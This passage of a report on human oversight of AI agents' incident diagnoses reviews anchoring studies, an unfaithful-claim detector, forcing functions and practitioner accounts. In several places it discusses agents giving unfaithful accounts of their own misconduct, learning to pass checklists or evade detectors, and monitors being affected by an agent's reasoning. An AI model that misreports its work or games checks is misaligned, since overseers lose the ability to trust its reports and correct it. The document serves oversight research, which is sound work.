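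The checklist's success in this example is not evidence that it would work elsewhere, because the payment failure is invented and anyone who already knows the cause can write questions that lead to it. A company could test the checklist with the same mix of correct reports and planted wrong ones that it would use to test timeouts.

### Software that checks the claims

Software could answer some of these questions faster than a person. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with the record of the work that came before it. The program picks out the claims it can check and gives a judgment, the evidence and a reason for each.

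FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already checked. An F1 score combines the share of false claims that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for supported claims, so it is not the chance that a report is right.

FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct. These percentages imply that it caught about 421 claims, missed 63 and raised 42 false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent had stated that installing some software created a certain file. The installation normally does this, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterward.

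For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.71% of them, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. FaithDetector's instructions drew on the eleven kinds of false claim, so it had something like a list of pitfalls. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the list may not explain all of FaithDetector's improvement.

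The tests covered only public software projects. Yang and colleagues note that their own judgments may share some of the detector's errors. They also warn that training an agent to avoid FaithDetector's alarms could teach it to evade detection. A company might want to try such a detector with and without the agent's written reasoning, since Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning.

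### When a clean result ends the search

Suppose someone runs FaithDetector on the payment report. The agent did find 100 connections in use and raise the limit, and the timeouts did stop, so FaithDetector could correctly approve those three claims. It might flag the claim that the limit was too low, because nothing in the transcript rules out other causes. But the researchers did not report its accuracy for each kind of claim, and unsupported causes are fairly rare in their collection, so its overall score is a poor guide to how often it would catch a claim like this.

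FaithDetector also can't compare a claim with a record the agent never opened. The request figures are not in the transcript, and the report contains no claim about them. A report can therefore pass every comparison and still leave out the most important fact.

This makes a large difference to the stopping rule. Suppose 60% of the agent's explanations are right and the detector never flags a correct one. If it flagged 87% of the wrong explanations, an unflagged explanation would have about a 92% chance of being right. If it flagged only 10%, because most wrong explanations fit everything the agent had looked at, the chance would be 62.5%. An engineer who assumed 92% when the true figure was 62.5% would estimate the expected loss from accepting the report at 3.2 hours instead of 15.

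No experiment has measured what people do after FaithDetector raises no alarm, but other studies give reason for concern. The students with a list of diagnoses became more confident even when the list omitted the right one. Most spacecraft operators who had received only a warning about the aid's faults missed a fault when the aid raised no alarm. Programmers overlooked most of the defects that automatic checks had missed, although they knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

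Yang and colleagues intend FaithDetector to support a reviewer, and they did not count a lack of alarms as a judgment that a claim was true. If a company shows the engineer a green tick when there is no alarm, the engineer could easily take it to mean that the claim is true. The company could instead have the software answer the checklist's first two questions and list the records the agent had not opened. For the payment failure, the engineer would then see that the claims about the logs and the new limit match the transcript, that the agent never looked at the request figures or the list of releases, and that nobody has tested the cause.

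## Forming a view before reading the agent's conclusion

An engineer who starts a timeout, names a rival cause or opens a checklist has already read in the agent's report that the connection limit was too low. These remedies all require the engineer to resist an idea they already have. A company can instead reduce the idea's influence from the start by changing what the engineer sees and when. It can ask for the engineer's own view before showing the agent's, put the evidence before the conclusion, or add a separate rating of how far to trust the report.

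### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

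In the ordinary versions, participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three cognitive forcing functions. In the first, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Help from the AI | Right ingredient picked out, all meals | Right ingredient picked out when the AI was wrong |
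|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing functions | 57% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled participants' success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall, participants did no better with the forcing functions than without them. The figures imply that when the AI was right, participants succeeded on about 67% of meals with the forcing functions and 72% without, so a small loss on good advice offset most of the gain on bad advice. If the AI had been right more than about four times in five, the loss would have exceeded the gain. An engineer might still accept that trade, because a wrong explanation can waste 40 hours and doubting a right one may take only a few minutes.

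The experiment found no measurable difference between the three forcing functions, so it doesn't show that writing down an answer first works better than a short wait.

Participants found the forcing functions more complex than the ordinary versions. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If a company lets its engineers choose the design they prefer, they may therefore pick the one that protects them least from the system's mistakes.

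*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort, but participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Asking both questions had no clear advantage over asking one.

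In the payment example, raising the connection limit makes sense only if each payment still sends about the usual number of requests. An engineer who has to write down that assumption knows to look up the number of requests per payment.

### When specialists judge first

Independent double reading of mammograms follows the same principle. Two radiologists each read the images without knowing the other's opinion, so neither can anchor on it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied the case where the other reader is an AI. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, while eight recorded their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

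When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who saw its answer from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, the radiologists who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was more accurate overall than either group, so resisting its influence brought no overall benefit. The study included few radiologists, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain.

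The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. An engineer could anchor on a first view in the same way. If they decide that a rush of customers caused the timeouts, they may dismiss the agent's explanation even when it is right.

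A form could reduce this risk by asking the engineer for two possible causes instead of one, and for a record that would distinguish between them. If the agent then names a different cause, the engineer should open that record before deciding who is right.

The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI marked one of these, the two groups agreed with it 67% and 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into such findings whatever the AI showed. They made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only weak evidence that judging first matters less when people already know a mistake would be serious.

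A later trial with doctors found no overall advantage in judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who wrote their own analysis first scored 75% on average before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, but the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

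The AI scored 87% without a physician, and the researchers had not planted errors in its answers. A physician who followed the AI would usually do well, so the trial is a poor test of whether judging first helps people catch mistakes. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians often revised their work. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

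Together, the experiments suggest that forming a view first makes people rely less on the machine, which helps when the machine is wrong and can hurt when it is right. A company has most reason to ask people for their own view first when it has little evidence that the agent is reliable, or when accepting a wrong explanation would do serious harm.

### Software that criticizes the person's diagnosis

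Software can also criticize a person's diagnosis instead of giving them one. Guerlain and colleagues studied software that did this for technologists in blood banks. The technologist has to do some diagnostic work before the software can respond, so they can't simply copy an answer.

The system in Everett and colleagues' trial produced its own diagnoses and a table that combined them with the physician's, showing who had proposed each one and which evidence supported or contradicted it. In an earlier study with the same cases, access to an ordinary version of GPT-4 had not significantly improved physicians' scores. The physicians in Everett's trial had more experience with AI, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement.

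The trial also revealed a problem with showing the person's view to the AI. Among 58 cases the researchers examined, the AI's list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of those where the AI had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% of those where it had worked first. The AI repeated them even though its instructions were to disregard the physician's answers when forming its own. A physician might mistake such agreement for an independent second opinion when the AI had partly repeated the physician's own.

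In the payment example, the software could save the agent's explanation before showing it the engineer's note, then ask the agent to compare the two. If the engineer suspects a rush of customers, the agent could point out that the number of payments was normal. This criticism would help even if the agent's explanation were wrong. But the agent might also argue that the retry loop wasn't the cause, so the engineer should ask which record supports each criticism.

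### Putting the evidence before the conclusion

An engineer who has no time for an independent diagnosis could at least read the relevant records before the agent's interpretation of them. Engineers at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, run automatic tests every night and search the logs of several devices when a test fails. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) built AI agents to do this search and report a likely cause, a confidence value, the relevant log entries and suggested next steps.

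Six Westermo employees reviewed reports on two real failures. They considered the log evidence one of the most useful parts, because it gave them a place to start even when they rejected the stated cause. They preferred to see the evidence first when investigating a failure, though the stated cause could be more useful at the start of a meeting.

The employees also worried that a wrong but plausible conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. One said that if the agent reports that something looks normal, "then you might not even think about looking there." The researchers had not calibrated the confidence values, and the employees found them hard to interpret but still wanted low or medium values to appear early in the report.

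The study records what six people thought of the reports. It can't show whether the evidence led to better diagnoses, because it did not compare evidence-first reports with conclusion-first ones and nobody had independently established the true causes of the failures.

*Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by engineers at Huawei that makes its evidence easy to check. The system uses statistics to reduce millions of log lines to a short list of unusual patterns. A language model then uses these patterns to write a ranked list of possible causes. Each report also gives the exact figures behind these causes. For example, one machine's address appeared in 15.3% of error records and in none of the records of successful requests. An engineer can confirm such a figure in the original data in under 30 seconds.

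Huawei's engineers said they adopted the system mainly because they could check individual figures. This shows that checkable evidence can make a tool more acceptable, but the researchers did not measure whether engineers rejected more of its wrong conclusions. A quick check could also make engineers too trusting if the figures are correct but the explanation is wrong.

The system's mistakes are another reason to show the evidence separately. In tests on 11 past incidents, it included the right cause among its first three in more than 90% of runs. In some of the other runs, the statistical analysis had found the right pattern but the language model ranked it too low, typically below a more interesting chain of events. An engineer who saw the pattern before reading the explanation would have a better chance of noticing the mistake.

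Changing the order alone would not fix the payment report, because the agent could still choose only evidence that fits its explanation. The company would do better to have separate software fill in the same table after every service failure, whatever cause the agent names.

| Record | During the failure | A week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in use | All 100 | Fewer than 100 |
| Number of payments | Normal | Normal |
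| Requests per payment | Many times higher than usual | Normal |
| Database response time | Slow for a few minutes | Normal |
| Software version | Released the day before | Older version |

The agent's explanation would come below the table. An engineer who looks at the table first can see that the service was sending far more requests than the payments required, and the last row gives a possible reason.

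A standard table can also leave out useful records, because someone has to decide in advance which ones to include. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues warn, for instance, that their system's comparison of failed and successful requests may not suit failures that make a service slow without producing many errors. The engineer should therefore be able to open other records, and the company should add a row when an investigation turns up a useful figure that was missing from the table.

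### A separate rating for each answer

An engineer with dozens of reports to read may not have time to study a table for each one. A separate rating could direct them to the reports that most need attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a rating with 72 physicians trained to use AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The study followed up their earlier trial of planted errors in ChatGPT's advice.

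Each physician worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on medical benchmarks, along with a percentage and a colored light for each recommendation. The percentage was the average of ratings by three AI models from different families.

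In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences lists the planned models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also produced the advice, so the rating was not fully independent. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who received this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They received the benchmark figure and the individual ratings together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The benchmark figure alone might have made some physicians more careful with every case.

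The lights may have been easier to use than the confidence values at Westermo because each color had a defined meaning. To the physician, a red light meant that a recommendation looked less reliable than ChatGPT's usual work, while "medium confidence" gives an engineer no such comparison.

Colors can also exaggerate small differences in confidence. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the AI marked a finding with a red triangle once its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 20% of the findings just below this cutoff and 48% of those just above it, even though they could also see the confidence figures. Among radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answers, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. An engineer might treat ratings of 59% and 61% very differently if only one is marked in red, and forming a view first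 might reduce this effect.

### When the rating is wrong

A mistaken red light can make an engineer waste time on a correct report, and a mistaken green light gives the engineer a second reason to stop looking when the report is wrong. The average improvement in Qazi and colleagues' trial combines all six cases, so it can't show how physicians responded to either mistake.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the closest evidence, a mammogram experiment in which the accuracy of even moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8% when the suggested category was wrong. A misleading green light might have a weaker effect because it doesn't identify a cause, but it would support an explanation the engineer has already read.

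The company that receives 200 reports a month can estimate how good a rating needs to be. Six of those reports are wrong, each wrong report wastes 40 hours if an engineer accepts it, and a one-hour check exposes half of the wrong ones. Suppose engineers check only the reports with a red light.

| Quality of the rating | Reports with a red light | Wrong reports among them | Hours spent checking | Hours saved on average |
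|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Poor | 21 | 1 | 21 | 20 |

The good rating saves a net 75 hours, while the poor one roughly breaks even. The poor rating does more damage if engineers rely on it to skip checks they would otherwise have made. Engineers should give an irreversible repair, for example, the same check whether the light is green or red.

Ratings from several models are most likely to fail when the models share a mistake, as they often did in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. For example, all three raters might be convinced that a full connection pool caused the failure if none of them sees the request figures, so they should receive the standard table as well as the report. They may also judge better without the agent's written reasoning, as Anthropic's monitor did.

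The company can test its rating on past failures with known causes by counting how many wrong explanations received a green light.

### Time, duplicated work and missing skills

Judging first does not always take longer. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray in both groups. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who judged first took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. But six of the 43 physicians in that group had not always followed the instructions, and some of those six had given the AI the case without their own answers. Without those six, judging first took 92 seconds (about 15%) longer.

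These participants had all the information in front of them, whereas an engineer has to collect it. A full diagnosis of the payment failure might take two hours and repeat much of the agent's work. If 95% of the agent's reports are right and each wrong one wastes 40 hours, even a diagnosis that exposed every wrong report would save an average of two hours per report. That is as long as the diagnosis takes, so the company would gain nothing. A ten-minute first look is worth the time if it exposes more than one in twelve of the wrong reports.

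To keep the first look short, the company could show the engineer the time of the failure, the symptoms and the standard table, then ask for two possible causes. It should hide both the agent's explanation and its repair until the engineer has answered, because a repair such as raising the connection limit reveals what the agent thought was wrong.

An engineer who doesn't know the service well might start with the same log as the agent, notice the full connection pool and reach the same wrong conclusion. They would then trust the agent's report more, because it would seem to confirm their own work. An engineer's agreement with the agent is weaker evidence the less they know about the system. For an unfamiliar service, it may be better to ask a colleague who knows it to form the first view.

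Regular use of agents could make this problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who leave most of the work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to supervise those agents, and that newcomers may never develop them. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. Engineers on the payment service could occasionally diagnose a low-risk failure themselves before anyone runs the agent.

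Mitchell and colleagues also propose that overseers write down their view before they see an agent's recommendation, partly so that it can be analysed later. Once the company has established the cause of a failure, it can compare that cause with the engineer's first view, the agent's explanation and the engineer's final decision. If engineers often start with the right cause and then give it up after reading the report, the agent is misleading them. If they rarely name the right cause, they need training, better records or help from someone who knows the service.

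## Does the medical evidence carry over to agent oversight?

Most of the evidence on timeouts, reflection and checklists comes from doctors diagnosing patients. A company that adopts these remedies for agent reports is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. An overseer who accepts a wrong report makes the same kind of error as a doctor who closes a case too early.
2. Some interventions reduce that error in medicine.
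3. Whatever makes those interventions work in medicine is also present in the oversight of agents.

If all three premises are true, the interventions should help overseers too. But a premise can hold for one intervention and fail for another, so the argument may support only some of them.

### A diagnosis that comes from someone else

A doctor who closes a case too early has often settled on their own explanation, whereas the engineer in the payment example accepted one from the agent, which was reporting on its own repair. One could object that the engineer's mistake was wrongly trusting the agent, and that remedies designed to make doctors question their own thinking won't correct it.

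Medicine has closer parallels. A family doctor who refers a patient to hospital often names a suspected disease in the letter, and a night doctor who hands over a patient passes on a diagnosis and a treatment. The handover is more like the payment report, because the night doctor has already acted on the diagnosis.

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested the effect of a diagnosis suggested by a family doctor. Each participant examined a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. The patient said his family doctor had sent him in with an emergency, a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung, depending on the group. Participants who heard about a clot got five minutes instead of four, to give them time to question that diagnosis.

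Among medical students, 92% recognized the heart attack when they heard no diagnosis, but only 27% did after hearing about a clot. Among physicians, the figure fell from 95% to 65%.

Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis asked about as many questions as those who heard none. They were more likely to find the right answer if they asked whether the pain spread elsewhere. Students who had listed spreading pain as a typical symptom in an earlier questionnaire were no more likely to ask about it, so they failed to use knowledge they had. Students also did little to test the diagnosis of a clot, typically asking one question specific to it.

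Routine gave the physicians some protection. Of the 23 who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either named the heart attack or ordered a full heart tracing, which would probably have revealed it. This is a good reason to give engineers the same table of records after every failure, whatever explanation the agent gives.

Two other experiments found no clear loss of accuracy. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, gave medical interns six referral letters. Average accuracy was 0.46 without a suggestion and 0.51 with a wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The interns listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether or not it was right. The letters gave them all the facts, while Meyer's participants had to ask for them. A wrong suggestion may do more harm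 when people have to collect the evidence themselves, as engineers do.

In *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025) simulated a handover in which 34 doctors took over an anesthetized patient whose breathing tube became blocked by mucus. Half had read that the patient had poorly controlled asthma, which pointed to a different cause. The median time to diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, but this was the time limit, so the task was probably too hard to reveal much of a difference.

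Records of real patients suggest that a few words can affect a doctor's search for a cause. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits by US veterans who had heart failure and were short of breath. When the nurse's note on arrival mentioned heart failure, physicians tested 8.8% of patients for a lung clot, compared with 13.4% of similar patients whose note didn't mention it. Within 30 days, doctors had found clots in about 1% of each group, so mentioning heart failure seems to have delayed diagnoses even though the risk was no lower.

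Nurses did not write these notes at random, and patients may have told the physicians the same thing directly. Ly and colleagues also think anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis. A patient with an undetected clot usually stays ill, which gives doctors another chance to find it, but the payment timeouts had stopped, so nothing would have prompted the engineer to look again until the database next slowed down.

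Following a suggestion is not always a bias. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that even a random number can act as an anchor. Unlike a random number, a competent colleague's diagnosis is evidence, and so is an explanation from an agent with a good record. The engineer should give that explanation some weight, but it is a mistake to let it replace the search that would test it. Meyer's results show that people can make this mistake with someone else's diagnosis, so the first premise holds reasonably well for the payment report.

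The medical evidence carries over less securely when an agent explains its own misconduct. The family doctor in Meyer's experiment had no stake in the answer, whereas Replit's agent and Mythos 5 were explaining their own actions, and training may have rewarded accounts that sounded convincing. A surgeon explaining why an operation went wrong would be a closer parallel, but none of these experiments tested one. Overseers might distrust an agent's account of its own actions, or they might believe it because the agent seems to know best what it did.

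### How much the medical trials prove

The second premise is that some interventions reduce early closure in medicine. The better results come from written cases and simulations, where reflection helped on hard cases and a list of possible causes helped when it included the right one. None of the trials with real patients clearly showed that a timeout or a checklist reduced diagnostic errors overall, so they do not establish the premise.

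These trials don't show that the interventions are useless either, because small trials can easily miss a real benefit. A company can also justify trying a remedy on weaker evidence than a hospital would need before requiring it everywhere.

Some of the support does not depend on medicine, because the programmers who did much better by testing a risk specific to their task were checking an AI agent's work. Even if every medical result turned out to be wrong, a company would still have some reason to direct its engineers to specific evidence, but almost no reason to require them to pause without telling them what evidence to examine.

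### Conditions that differ from medicine

Even if an intervention works in medicine, it depends on the person having time to search, enough knowledge to recognize a mistake, and access to evidence that doesn't come from the account being checked. People overseeing agents can lack all three.

Agents can produce far more than people have time to read. DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast episode, describes a team of 22 engineers that releases half a million lines of code a week and reads almost none of it. If they split the reading, each engineer would have to read about 570 lines an hour for a full 40-hour week. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls arrive quickly and in scattered places, so it can be impossible in practice to find out even why the agent chose a tool.

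Overseers can check only some of the reports, but software or another agent usually has to choose which ones. Anthropic's July search missed an incident this way.

A senior doctor reviewing a junior's diagnosis usually knows more than the junior, but an engineer may know less than the agent about the system that failed. In the medical studies, reflection helped mainly people who knew enough to benefit from it, and the physicians in Meyer's study resisted the wrong diagnosis much better than the students did.

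However, testing an explanation can take less knowledge than finding one. An engineer who has never heard of a retry loop can still try the old connection limit on a copy of the service, and ask a colleague for help if the timeouts don't return.

An agent's reports can change in response to a checklist, whereas a disease does not change because a doctor uses one. If a developer rewards reports that list evidence against their own conclusion, the agent may learn to include a harmless item in every report. Reports will then keep passing the checklist after it has stopped catching mistakes. Yang and colleagues' warning about training against their detector applies to any check based on what the agent writes.

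A company that uses an agent but doesn't train it may be able to keep its checks out of the developer's training. It can also rely on results the agent doesn't write, such as the request figures or a test on a copy of the service, as long as the agent can't alter the figures or the test.

### Failures that engineers can repeat

In one respect, the interventions have a better chance of working with software than with patients. An engineer can often run the failed version and the previous one side by side, changing one thing at a time, while a doctor can't give the same patient the illness again without the suspected cause. Anthropic used this advantage when it reran Mythos 5.

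A pause or a rival explanation may help engineers more than it helped participants in the medical experiments who had only a written case, because engineers can use it to run a decisive test.

Many software repairs are also reversible, so accepting a doubtful explanation for a few hours may do little harm. But an agent's repair can make a failure harder to understand. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) predicts that agents will fix many failures on their own and then make a complex one worse. The engineers who step in would have to work out the original fault and the effects of the agents' attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents keep trying. Engineers also cannot fully undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a malicious package.

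### When the machine is the better diagnostician

The argument so far assumes that more human searching improves the result. If an agent diagnoses failures better than its overseer, an overseer who keeps searching may replace more right answers than wrong ones.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) strengthens this objection. Its system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

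Suppose a physician reviewed every diagnosis the system made on the very hard cases. The system would be wrong in 17% of them. If the physician corrected 36% of those mistakes, accuracy would rise by about six percentage points. But overturning 7% of the system's correct diagnoses would cancel this gain. The 36% is probably too high, because the cases the system gets wrong may be harder than average for physicians too.

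Doctors sometimes reject good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Each participant could name up to three diagnoses.

| Who made the diagnosis | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 37.2% |
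| Participants who saw GPT-5's suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing its suggestion, participants corrected only 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, so this figure doesn't show how often participants resisted bad advice.

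These results are strong evidence against asking people to be generally skeptical of a capable machine. They are weaker evidence against searching, because people can search and still accept the machine's explanation. An engineer who looks up the request figures and finds them normal can accept the report with more confidence. Accuracy suffers only when the engineer rejects a correct explanation. A company could reduce that risk by requiring engineers to name a record that contradicts the agent's report before they reject it.

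MAI-DxO also includes some of the remedies tested on doctors. Its AI "doctors" act as a panel that proposes, debates and checks diagnoses before the system settles on one. 박 (2026) describes this design in a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, and relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that Microsoft compared its system with generalists, while hospitals normally give cases this difficult to specialists or teams.

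EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat humans in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. Many of those models were probably weaker than today's, so the review is more useful as a warning about easy tests than as an estimate of what current systems can do.

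### What practitioners report

Engineers who use agents during failures describe both impressive diagnoses and familiar mistakes. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon Web Services. One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., responses from an AI model began to stall. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis, the alternatives it had ruled out and a recommended next step, so the engineer on duty only had to read the report and decide what to do.

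A week earlier, an alarm had looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that two groups accounted for 96.5% of the errors. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. The payment agent needed to make the same kind of comparison but didn't.

Kiro's agent links every claim to the query behind it, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Somarouthu's team sells the tool it describes, but an overseer can use these safeguards regardless of who recommends them. In *A tale of two incident responses*, another vendor, Grafana Labs, credits an assistant with finding a cause 3.5 times faster. The assistant tested several explanations in parallel, a form of forced alternatives, but a single incident can't show how often this works.

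Anthropic's own reliability engineers have seen the opposite result. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but says it still struggles to tell causes from correlations. According to a daily.dev summary of a news report on the talk, Claude mistook a broken cache for a capacity problem but also caught a case of fraud that people would have missed.

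Practitioners disagree most about whether agents should make repairs. Boris Tane, quoted by Hochstein, wants agents to respond first and call a person only when they can't resolve a problem. Nawaz Dhandala, the founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, told DevOps Paradox that he would now let an agent respond first, though he wouldn't have six months earlier. He would still have a person approve its fix. Both men run companies that could benefit from agents responding first.

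Beth Adele Long, an incident specialist quoted in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), would generally give agents read-only access during incidents. She also cites the view that an AI's bad predictions harm performance much more than its good ones help.

In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026), Kalache expects agents to shorten most incidents but lengthen the complex ones, because engineers will have had less practice on routine failures. He recommends practice on simulated incidents, as in pilot training, and works for a company that has helped develop them. His forecast is untested. If it is right, an agent's early success could leave engineers less able to catch its later mistakes.

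Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by the software company Splunk. In the survey, 62% said they often use agents to work out why systems broke, while 56% said they can't measure the quality of the agents' output. A large majority said agents helped them notice problems sooner, but 14% said recovery had become slower. Respondents also described a "verification tax", the time they spend double-checking an agent's reasoning. A company that can't measure how often its agents are right can't tell whether its staff spend too much or too little time checking them.

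### Mistakes that an average hides

If an agent finds the cause of ordinary failures more often than engineers do, engineers should usually accept its explanation. But high average accuracy doesn't justify trusting every report equally, because some mistakes are more likely to recur or stay hidden.

An agent can repeat a mistake without any further training. Kiro's agent searches summaries of closed tickets before it investigates a new alarm, and the team stores engineers' corrections for use in every later session. Somarouthu credits this with steady improvement. But if the payment engineer wrongly accepted the connection limit as the cause and closed the ticket, a similar system would offer that explanation the next time requests timed out. The explanation would then appear to have human approval, and asking the same agent to check it would help little.

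Other mistakes may stay hidden because training rewards agents for convincing accounts. This risk is greatest when an agent reports on its own actions, such as skipping work or breaking a rule. An agent's success in diagnosing patients or servers is poor evidence that it will explain its own misconduct correctly.

Suppose 10 of a company's 200 monthly reports concern the agent's own mistakes. The agent is right in half of these and in 98% of the others. As before, accepting a wrong report wastes 40 hours, and a one-hour check exposes half of the wrong ones.

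| Subject of the report | Reports a month | Right | Average saving from a one-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service failures | 190 | 98% | 0.4 hours |
| The agent's own mistakes | 10 | 50% | 10 hours |
| All reports together | 200 | 96% | 0.9 hours |

An engineer who applied the stopping rule to the combined figure would check nothing, because each check takes an hour and saves less than that on average. Checking only the ten reports on the agent's own mistakes would take 10 hours and save 100. If the payment timeouts returned after the agent raised the limit, its next report would also belong in this group, because the agent would have to explain why its own repair had failed.
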